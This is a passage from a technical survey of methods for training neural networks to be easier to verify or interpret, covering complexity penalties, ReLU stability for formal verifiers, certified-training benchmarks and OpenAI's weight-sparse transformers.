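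Parts outside the circuit did not affect the output when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with values from other inputs or with averages, but they did when activations were set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The result could arise because the loss penalises a part for varying, so a neuron that outputs 5 on every training input incurs no penalty even if the rest of the network depends on that 5. As they acknowledge, nothing keeps the value at 5 on other kinds of input.

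So a model trained with a penalty that relies on samples may match its explanation only on the training inputs. A proof would have to establish that the neuron is constant on every input, and the strictness loss does little to make that easier. In the layer whose weights Gupta and colleagues plot, the distribution looks much like that of an ordinarily trained model. The unexplained parts now have little effect on typical inputs, but a proof that works from the weights may still have to bound just as many of them.

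### Adding noise and rounding weights

Another suggestion came up in online discussion of the four-number proofs. One could add random noise to every neuron, or to the residual stream between layers, both during training and afterwards:

h ← h + ε, where ε is random with standard deviation σ.

Training would also need a penalty on large weights or activations, because otherwise the network could make the noise negligible by scaling up its signals. Any mechanism the network relies on would then have to be larger than the noise. An analyst who knows how σ spreads through the layers could dismiss anything smaller as structureless.

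However, a mechanism spread across many channels can stay below the threshold in each one. Suppose 2,500 channels carry the same signal, each at a tenth of the noise level. Each channel looks like noise, but averaging them reduces independent noise by a factor of 50, leaving the signal five times as strong as the noise. To rule this out, the analyst would have to check combinations of channels, which brings back the original problem of proving that no pattern exists. Gaussian noise also has no maximum, so any guarantee about such a model could hold only with high probability.

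Coarse rounding has a firmer effect. If training allows only weights that are multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.04 becomes exactly zero and a proof can ignore it, while 0.06 becomes 0.1. The model uses these rounded weights, so it has no nonzero weights smaller than 0.1 in magnitude. Many weights of 0.1 can still add up, however. The person who suggested adding noise thought rounding would work somewhat similarly but be harder to analyse, since it limits the information in each weight rather than along each path. No published work seems to have tested either method as an aid to compact proofs.

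The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would rather leave the noise where it is. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long term and proposes heuristic arguments instead. ARC scores each explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

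ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, its outputs count as 256 coincidences, or 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three times out of four on random inputs, takes one bit and lowers the total to about 107 bits. Pointing out that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and explains all the outputs.

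ARC hopes to find such explanations for neural networks by adjusting candidate explanations to minimise total surprise. It expects to have to do this while the model is training, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoors, but it has not yet tried this. ARC has applied the general approach to the four-number model, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did, though without the certainty of a proof.

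### Charging for complexity

The most familiar penalties can be used without explaining how the network works. L2 adds up the squares of the weights, L1 adds up their absolute values, and L0 counts the weights that aren't zero. L2 pushes less on a weight as it gets smaller, so it tends to leave many tiny weights, which is about the worst outcome for a proof. L1 pushes equally hard on small and large weights, so it can drive many of them to zero or close to it. L0 suits proofs best, but changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the count, so the penalty gives training no gradient to follow. A common workaround is to attach a random on-off gate to each weight and penalise the expected number of gates that are on.

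A lower L1 penalty doesn't always mean a simpler network. For example, two layers with a ReLU between them might have absolute weights that add up to 100 in the first layer and 1 in the second. Ignoring biases, dividing the first layer's weights by ten and multiplying the second layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. The L1 total drops from 101 to 20, while a bound that multiplies the two layers' totals stays at 100.

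Description-length penalties are meant to measure complexity more faithfully. Applying a simplicity criterion to neural networks goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993, among others. Training minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of a code that specifies the network and |D:H| is the length of the data when encoded using the network's predictions, which is equivalent to the usual prediction loss.

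In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that small weights can still store information in their decimal places, and that a single weight could in principle hold a whole corpus. Their encoding writes each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234, although smaller, becomes 1117/50,000 and takes many more.

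They tested this on small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. For each of six artificial languages, they started from a network that was already correct and let an evolutionary search change it, keeping the variants with the best penalised scores. These are some of the results, with the length of the network's code first and, in brackets, how far its test loss ended above the best possible:

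| Language | Correct network at the start | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

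L1 and L2 led the evolutionary search away from correct networks towards larger ones that fitted accidents of the training data. The comparison somewhat favours description length, because it uses the code lengths that description length minimises, and because the correct network for matched parentheses came from a description-length search. The gap also narrowed when Abudy and colleagues fixed the layout and let only the weights change. L1 then ended 1.1% above the optimum for matched parentheses. But ordinary gradient training with either penalty also moved correct networks away from the solution. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had found much the same for one simple language, where the correct solution is an optimum under description length but not under L1 or L2.

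On the fragment of English, the description-length penalty cut the length of the network's code by more than half, but the resulting network gave zero probability to at least one symbol that can correctly come next. This matters for verification because the penalty simplified the network but also introduced a definite error.

At its best, though, this approach produces networks that can be proved correct. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a description-length score for several such languages and for addition. The resulting networks were small and transparent, and the researchers could formally prove that they are perfectly accurate on input sequences of any length.

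A simple counter shows why exact, simple weights matter. To check whether a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's, a network can add 1 to a counter for each a and subtract 1 for each b. With weights of exactly 1 and −1, a short induction proves that the counter returns to zero for matching runs of any length. If the second weight were −0.999, the counter would drift by 0.001 per pair. Tests on short strings would probably miss this error, but it would reach 1 after 1,000 pairs.

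The drawback is that code length is hard to minimise. It changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and evolutionary search struggles even with small networks. According to Abudy and colleagues, a limitation of the search kept the earlier project from learning matched parentheses and brackets. Coarsely rounding the weights is perhaps the nearest substitute that works with ordinary training, since it also limits how much information a weight can hold.

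A penalty can also act on a network's layout. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrow an idea from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. They place each neuron at a point in space and charge for the length of each connection times its absolute weight:

penalty = Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j. A weight of 0.5 costs four times as much over a distance of 4 as over a distance of 1. During training, the method also swaps neurons' places to shorten connections. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sums up the recipe as "L1 + Local + Swap".

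Liu and colleagues aim for a network that splits into visible modules, which could in principle make a proof much shorter. With two modules of 100 cases each, a proof has 200 cases to check if the modules don't interact, but may have 10,000 if they do. Even a faint connection would spoil the separation, so the penalty would have to bring the weights between modules to exactly zero, or someone would have to remove them afterwards. Nobody seems to have measured whether the method shortens a proof.

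### A smaller network or a shorter computation

All these complexity penalties are meant to make the network itself simpler. Gross argued in the interview with Filan that a compact proof compresses something slightly different, the computation of running the network on every input, and either can be simple when the other is not. A loop, for instance, is a very short program, but writing out everything it does may take a long time. Conversely, making a network much wider and training it to be sparse would give it more parameters but might greatly reduce the computation it does on each input.

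In a hypothetical example, a dense network has a million weights and uses all of them on each of 10,000 inputs, so checking every input takes 10 billion multiplications. A wider replacement has five million weights but uses only 50,000 of them on any one input, so the same check takes 500 million multiplications. The brute-force proof is therefore twenty times shorter, even though the network is five times larger.

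Gross made a similar point about DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with between 600 and 700 billion parameters. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each input, so he would expect a proof about it to be roughly as long as one for a 40-billion-parameter model, even before anyone understands how it works.

A description-length penalty would be higher for the wider network, and an L1 or L0 penalty might be too, depending on the network's weights. None of these penalties measures the work done per input. The recurrent networks avoid this problem because induction covers strings of every length at once, but induction requires a mechanism that repeats exactly. In other networks, idle parts reduce the work only if it takes little work to identify them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing step identifies them for each token, but a proof that groups many inputs together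 has to establish that a part stays idle for the whole group, a check that is unnecessary for a weight of exactly zero.

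## Timed runs of formal verifiers on networks trained to be verified

A proof about a group of inputs is shorter when parts of the network behave the same way across the group. Formal verifiers exploit this, so running them directly measures whether training has made a network easier to verify. Researchers train two versions of a network, run the same verifier on both, and compare how long it takes and how many properties it proves. In some of these comparisons, the verifier ran more than a hundred times faster on the version trained for verification, though that version was often less accurate.

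### What the solver has to prove

Most of these studies use image classifiers and a single property, local robustness. Take a picture x of a handwritten 7. The network gives each digit j a score f(x)ⱼ, and the property holds if

f(x′)₇ > f(x′)ⱼ for every other digit j, and for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. A proof covers only this image of a 7 and versions of it altered within this limit, so a 7 in someone else's handwriting requires a separate proof. Researchers therefore attempt the proof on many test images and report certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver completes the proof within a time limit.

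An exact solver looks for the x′ that makes the 7's lead over another digit as small as possible. Without ReLUs, this would be a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Each ReLU adds a bend at the point where its input crosses zero. The solver starts by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input over all the allowed pictures. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on and the solver can treat it as a straight line. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off and the solver can drop it. Both kinds of neuron are stable. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and the solver gives it an extra variable r, which must be 0 or 1:

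z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ a − l(1 − r).

Here a is the neuron's input and z is its output. Setting r to 1 forces z to equal a, and setting r to 0 forces z to be zero. When the bounds are too loose to determine r, the solver tries both values, which is called a case split.

U unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵁ cases, so each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst case, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out. Solvers rarely visit every case, and *SART* (2026) argues that unstable neurons do not always need one on-off variable each. The general problem is still NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the problem remains hard even after random changes to the weights.

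### An example with three neurons

Suppose a network has one input, x, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and three neurons:

A = ReLU(x + 2), B = ReLU(5x), C = ReLU(6x).

Let the right answer's lead be A + B − C. The input to A lies between 1 and 3, so A is stable. B and C are unstable, because their inputs run from −5 to 5 and from −6 to 6. Taking the worst case of each neuron separately gives a lead of 1 + 0 − 6 = −5, which is too low to prove the answer right. Solvers usually start with a better shortcut, in which r can be any fraction between 0 and 1, but here that still gives only −1.

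Splitting the problem into cases shows that the right answer always wins. If x is negative or zero, B and C are both off and the lead is x + 2, which is at least 1. If x is positive, both are on and the lead is (x + 2) + 5x − 6x = 2. Two unstable neurons could have required four cases, but B and C switch on at the same point, so there are only two.

If training had added 7 to the inputs of both B and C, all three neurons would stay on over the whole range, and the lead would be (x + 2) + (5x + 7) − (6x + 7) = 2, with no split needed. Stable neurons let the solver merge layers and cancel terms exactly, whereas the quick-to-compute bounds for the toy transformers lost this cancellation. But the network would also behave differently, because its lead used to fall as x became more negative and would now be constant. Making neurons stable flattens the network around each image, and too much flattening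 removes bends that the network needs for its task.

### Sparsity first, then stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, set the pattern for this research. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of their networks had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. They began with adversarial training, in which an attack finds harmful changes to the training images and the network learns from the changed images. Then they added one measure at a time and gave the solver two minutes per image. These are the results for MNIST with ε = 0.1:

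| Training | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

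The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because that network took so long to verify that Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images instead of 10,000, with an hour for each. Even with an hour per image, the solver proved far less than it later proved in two minutes. All five networks kept the right label on about 95% of images under a strong attack, which suggests they were about equally robust. Nearly all of the rise from 19% to 94% therefore came from making robustness easier to prove.

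Xiao and colleagues attribute the early gains to weight sparsity, because zero weights leave the solver with fewer variables. But the L1 penalty also removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons. In the first layer, changing every pixel by up to ε can shift a neuron's input by up to ε × Σ|w|, where the sum runs over the neuron's weights. Smaller weights therefore narrow the range of the neuron's input, making it less likely to include zero. Pruning small weights is a cleaner test of sparsity, because setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero hardly changed the number of unstable neurons. It still almost halved the solving time and reduced the setup time per problem from 79 seconds to 19.

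The next step pruned neurons that rarely switch. If a neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replaced it with zero, and if it was off for fewer than 10%, they replaced it with a straight line. The last step added a penalty on instability itself:

stability loss = −Σ tanh(1 + u·l), summed over all ReLUs.

When l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the neuron's term is close to −1, the lowest it can be. For bounds of −2 and 2, the term is close to +1. A simple count of unstable neurons, like an L0 penalty, would give training no gradient. During training, Xiao and colleagues estimated the bounds by interval arithmetic, which can label a stable neuron unstable but never the reverse, so the loss penalises every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

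The next table compares networks that already had all the sparsity measures and neuron pruning, without and with the stability loss:

| Images and ε | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 6.4 s → 0.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.4 s → 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.8 s → 2.8 s |
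| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.8 s → 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.9 s → 22.3 s |

For digits, the stability loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These speedups exclude the time needed to set up the problem. With set-up included, the total time for MNIST at ε = 0.1 fell from about 16 seconds per image to 5.5, about a threefold speedup.

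The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, certified accuracy almost tripled, but the network misclassified many more ordinary images, and its accuracy under attack fell from 31% to 27%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 may need more unstable neurons.

The larger network was also harder to verify. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, with the stability loss, it had slightly higher accuracy under attack than the small one (93.3% against 92.1%) but much lower certified accuracy (59.6% against 80.7%).

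### Sparse weights alone, in a classifier for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, give evidence about sparsity without a stability loss. They trained networks to judge whether a power grid would stay within its limits if any one of several lines failed. They started with a dense network, then repeatedly set the smallest weights to zero and retrained until 80% of the weights were zero.

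On a grid with nine connection points, test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%. The average time to find the largest region around an operating point in which the network's classification cannot change fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3 seconds. One harder problem was to find how far generation and load could rise from zero before the classification changed, and the time to solve it fell from 473 seconds to about two.

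The second grid had 162 connection points, and its neural network had four layers of 100 neurons. The solver had not finished with the dense version after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds on the sparse one, which was also slightly more accurate on the test set (99.7% against 99.3%). Each comparison involves only one dense and one sparse network, so luck in training could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

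These proofs also cover much more than small changes to one example. For the larger grid, the network's 17 inputs are the outputs of generators and wind farms. The solver proved that the network classifies every operating point as insecure when all 17 are below 65.2% of their ranges and the grid's power balances. The true limit is 66.2%. Such broad guarantees are feasible partly because the network has so few inputs, compared with 784 for a digit image.

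Through the proofs, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also found that on the smaller grid, the sparse network slightly overestimated the safe region around zero load, while the dense network slightly underestimated it. Overestimating is the dangerous mistake for a grid operator, and it can't be detected from the half-point difference in test accuracy.

### Training neurons to behave consistently

The stability loss depends on bounds, which become looser in deeper networks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing them. They compare each neuron's input for an image x with its input for a changed copy x′, and count the neuron as consistent if both have the same sign. In its ideal form, their method minimises

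task loss − β × (the number of consistent neurons at the worst x′ within ε of x).

In practice, they replace the count with the cosine similarity between a layer's inputs for x and for x′, and they add a penalty for differences in the network's final output. An attack searches for the x′ where the two disagree most. The attack may miss a worse x′, so this doesn't guarantee that a neuron is stable, but the verifier checks stability afterwards.

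The consistency loss had the clearest advantage in a network with about two million parameters, trained on MNIST. At ε = 0.2, the verifier proved 46.3% of the properties for the network trained with this loss, compared with 1.5% for Xiao and colleagues' stability loss and 2.3% for the better of two standard forms of adversarial training. All four networks had a test accuracy of at least 99%. Combining the consistency and stability losses raised the proved share to 88.5% and lowered test accuracy by half a percentage point.

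At ε = 0.3, the consistency method alone kept 52.5% of the neurons stable, yet the verifier proved nothing within two minutes. The layer sizes imply about 48,000 ReLUs, so more than 20,000 were still unstable on average, and a high percentage of stable neurons doesn't help much when that many unstable ones remain.

Liu and colleagues present the method as preserving accuracy, which is fair for MNIST but not for the photographs in CIFAR-10. There, their largest network had a test accuracy of 64.9% with default settings, compared with 74.1% with the stability loss, but the verifier proved 39% of properties at 2/255 instead of 12%. At 8/255 it proved 0.5%. They also chose β separately for their larger and smaller networks but kept the other methods' published settings, which probably favoured their own. In a second CIFAR-10 comparison, they tuned the methods to similar accuracies, and theirs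 still had the highest share of properties proved.

Their results also show that solving time alone can be misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the verifier averaged only 14 seconds per property for one adversarially trained network at ε = 0.2, but it proved just 0.1% of the properties. The average was low because the verifier quickly found counterexamples to most of the others. For properties it either proved or left undecided, the average was almost the full two minutes.

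### Where the measurements stand in 2026

The leading approach now is certified training, which puts a verifier's bound directly into the loss. At each step, interval arithmetic carries the whole range of allowed images through the network and produces an upper bound on the worst possible loss. One widely used version minimises

α × (that upper bound) + (1 − α) × (the loss under attack).

Training networks to be verified is close to Gross's proposal to train a model against the error terms of its own proof, and people have tried it at some scale. Interval bounds are loose, yet training with them currently gives the best results. But a network trained to suit one easily computed bound may not suit another. Xiao and colleagues cite a case where one group's bound certified less than 10% of inputs on a network that another group had trained for a different bound. Exact solvers don't have this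 problem, but they may run out of time.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) report that networks trained this way are easier to verify but generally perform far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. They also found many published comparisons unreliable, because researchers had reported one setting per method and often tuned it poorly. When Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, most methods did better than their published results, but the progress of recent years looked smaller, especially for large ε. No method was best throughout. Their search included an L1 penalty because it has proved useful for certified training.

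The most recent figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark of six networks from certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one reached 83.5% test accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy, compared with 61.1% and 45.9% for Xiao and colleagues' small network with the stability loss. At 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, up from 40.5% and 20.3%. The improvement isn't due to better training alone, since the newer solver also had up to 1,000 seconds per image instead of 120.

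Even at 1,000 seconds, the solver left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe exact verification as a growing bottleneck. A wider version of the 2/255 network had better test accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the solver ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. Those undecided images could more than account for the difference in certified accuracy, so the wider network may be just as robust.

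Some networks in the competition are large, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties checked on it allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers are much smaller. They have two or three layers with three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the language benchmark, a separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verified network, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, then classifies the sentence from that list.

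Bugs in a solver's code can also make its verdicts wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require solvers to output proofs that another program can check.

### Easier to prove, but not easier to understand

To create Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that some stable neurons became unstable while every output stayed the same. This makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the weights express a function, which is a good reason to think that training can reduce it. It also means that a network can become easier to verify without computing a simpler function.

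Training for stability usually changes the function, so researchers end up verifying a different network from the one they started with. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection and instead builds the search for stable neurons into the verifier, which leaves the network unchanged. After each case split, the verifier looks for neurons that have become stable within that case. This keeps the network's accuracy but gives up the gains from training for stability.

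Either approach produces a verdict on a property, backed by bounds and possibly a long list of cases. Someone who read all the cases for the handwritten 7 would learn that its lead never disappears, but not which strokes the network relies on. Unlike the compact proofs about toy transformers, these verdicts don't depend on anyone understanding the mechanism, so the method works on networks that no one has explained. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis say that pruning makes a network more interpretable because only the strongest connections remain, but they didn't test whether anyone could work out from those connections how the network reaches its output.

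## Language models trained with most weights at zero: method and main result

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse connections make a language model easier to understand. They trained transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero, then measured how many connections each model needed for simple tasks. These sets of connections, called circuits, were about sixteen times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. OpenAI announced the work in November 2025, and Gao and colleagues published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

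A dense transformer can spread a concept over hundreds of residual channels without penalty. If each neuron has only a few dozen connections, as OpenAI puts it, any connection used to spread a concept is unavailable for something else, so training should favor keeping the concept in one place.

A short post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes weight sparsity from two related ideas. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to each other. Weight sparsity automatically produces circuit sparsity if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features. The post describes this as the method's big advantage, because one can then be sure that there are no interference weights. This holds only to the extent that each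 neuron represents one concept. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still somewhat spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

### The training step

Training differs from the ordinary procedure mainly in one extra operation, the fourth in this list:

1. Run the model on a batch of code and compute the gradient of the prediction loss for every weight, including the weights that are currently zero.
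2. If the root mean square of the gradient is above 1, scale the gradient down until it equals 1. Training was unstable without this.
3. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
4. In each matrix, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
5. During the first half of training, lower k slightly before the next step.

For each weight w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With Gao and colleagues' settings, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

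m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, v ← 0.95v + 0.05g², w ← w − η[m/(√v + 0.1) + 0.1w],

where η is the learning rate. The 0.1 added to √v is unusually large, since the common default is 10⁻⁸. With the default, a weight whose gradient is consistently tiny still takes a nearly full step. With 0.1, it hardly moves.

Here is what happens to a matrix of four weights when k is 2:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
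|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After zeroing | 0.49 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Weight 3 has replaced weight 2. Weight 2 can still become nonzero again, because Gao and colleagues zero only the weights and keep the gradients and running averages for every entry. But weight 2 starts from zero at each step, so it has to exceed the smallest surviving weight in a single update.

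The same fraction of entries stays nonzero in every matrix, and the rule also covers the token embeddings and the biases (the constant terms). Because this is a fixed limit and not a penalty, L0 (the number of nonzero weights) exactly equals the number the researchers chose. They can therefore make a model wider without adding nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising L0 through random on-off gates, the usual workaround. On a toy language task, this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, the gates often switched off all the weights and the model stopped learning, so they had to keep the penalty from pushing L0 below a set minimum.

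### Tightening the limit

A model that starts out sparse has to commit to a few connections before it has learned which ones are useful. Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and lower L0 in a straight line. If N is the total number of weights, K is the target and p is the share of training completed, then

L0 = N − (N − K) × p/0.5 until p reaches 0.5, and L0 = K after that.

For the largest and sparsest models, it worked better to spread the decrease over the first 80% of training.

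The learning rate has to change at the same time. Gao and colleagues take an ordinary schedule, which rises during the first 1% of training and then declines, and multiply it by 1/√L0. Without this factor, gradually reducing L0 brought no benefit. For a model that ends with one weight in 1,000 nonzero, the factor grows about 32-fold, mostly near the end of the reduction. When the reduction is 90% complete, about a tenth of the weights are still nonzero and the factor has only tripled.

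They chose this factor because smaller values of L0 needed higher learning rates. This is likely because a zeroed weight has to become larger than one of the kept weights in a single update to replace it. When fewer weights are kept, the smallest of them is larger, so replacing it takes a bigger step.

A bug made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Gao and colleagues left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse at prediction and very slightly harder to interpret.

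### Changes to the transformer

The model is close to GPT-2. Most experiments use eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and texts of up to 256 tokens. Several details differ from the standard design, mostly to make zeros meaningful or to keep the few nonzero weights for useful computation.

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each half-layer reads it. The usual method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average, which turns zeros into nonzero values. For example, four channels holding 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 6, −2, −2 and −2 before rescaling. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which keeps zeros at zero because it only divides by the root mean square, so the same channels become 2, 0, 0 and 0. One can also merge RMSNorm's own weights into the next matrix without adding nonzero entries.

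The method limits activations as well as weights. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. In a model with 2,048 channels, a layer therefore reads at most 512 for any one token. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. This selection also makes proofs harder, because whether a value is kept depends on all the values it is compared with.

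A neuron that loses all its connections is dead, since it can no longer affect anything. To make this rarer, the zeroing operation leaves every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights. This has the most effect in the sparsest models. If one weight in 1,000 survives, a neuron that could read from 2,048 channels would otherwise keep about two of those connections. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use the rule again. Many neurons still died with the rule in place, and it made predictions worse. Its effect on interpretability was unclear, and it may keep alive some neurons that do nothing useful.

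Attention heads have only 16 channels each in most of the experiments. Gao and colleagues report, from informal observation, that small heads are more likely to have a single recognisable function, though they use the hardware less efficiently.

The one dense part is a bigram table, which adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current token. In Python, for example, `import` often follows certain tokens whatever else is in the file, and without the table the model would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to memorise such facts. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, each with an obvious meaning. Each pair of tokens has its own entry, so pairs don't have to share residual channels. Sharing channels produced the spurious connection from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' tiny model.

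Most of the models have no positional embeddings (the extra inputs that normally encode where each token stands), since leaving them out hardly affected prediction. Some models have attention sinks. These add a learned constant, b, to the softmax, so that token i gets the share

e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)),

where the s values are attention scores. When all the scores are far below b, the head attends to almost nothing. Without a sink, the shares have to add up to one even when no token is relevant. Gao and colleagues found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on prediction.

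### Data, sizes and a smaller version

The training text is Python code generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would let interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but they did not test what happens without it. They trained some of the smaller models on the simple code alone. Training for longer improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

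In the main comparisons, the number of nonzero weights (L0) ranges from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights ranges from millions to well over a billion. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training them takes far more computation than training an equally capable dense model.

Gao and colleagues released the weights of all their sparse models, along with the pruned circuits. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* has code for running the models and viewing the circuits. The code for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), an independent replication, is probably the better starting point for training one, because it also includes the pruning method and trains about three times faster in its author's tests. The replication uses two-layer models and 2 billion tokens of short stories. Its sparse models range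 from 1,024 channels with one weight in 64 nonzero to 4,096 channels with one in 500. It lowers L0 exponentially instead of linearly, which slightly improved prediction.

### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

To compare models, Gao and colleagues needed behaviours small enough to isolate. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. These are six of them:

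| Task | Choices | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | `')` or `")` | The quotation mark that opened it |
| Close a list | `]` or `]]` | How deeply the list is nested |
| Use a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether an earlier line made it a set or a string |
| Continue a loop header | `in` or `:` | Whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop |
| Open a file | `'r'` or `'w'` | The file's name |
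| Set up a loop | `enumerate` or `range` | Whether the loop has two variables or one |

Examples come in pairs. In the string task, the two examples in a pair differ only in the opening quotation mark, so a model can't do well by relying on anything else in the text.

Gao and colleagues chose simple tasks with unambiguous answers, which ought to favour small circuits, as should the simple code in the training data. They used the same dataset and tasks for the dense models, so these choices don't readily explain a difference between the sparse and dense models. But the difference could be larger or smaller for behaviour that doesn't reduce to a choice between two tokens.

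### Finding the smallest circuit

For each task, Gao and colleagues delete as many nodes as they can while keeping the model's task loss at 0.15 or below. If only the two answers count, a loss of 0.15 means the right one gets a probability of about 86%. They delete a node by mean ablation, which replaces its activation with its average over the pretraining data. They delete the same nodes for every example and at every token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task rather than a separate one for each input.

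With a separate switch for every neuron, attention channel, and read or write of a residual channel, there are far too many combinations to try. Gao and colleagues instead learn the switches by gradient descent. Each node i has a number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and the model runs with

xᵢ′ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)x̄ᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise.

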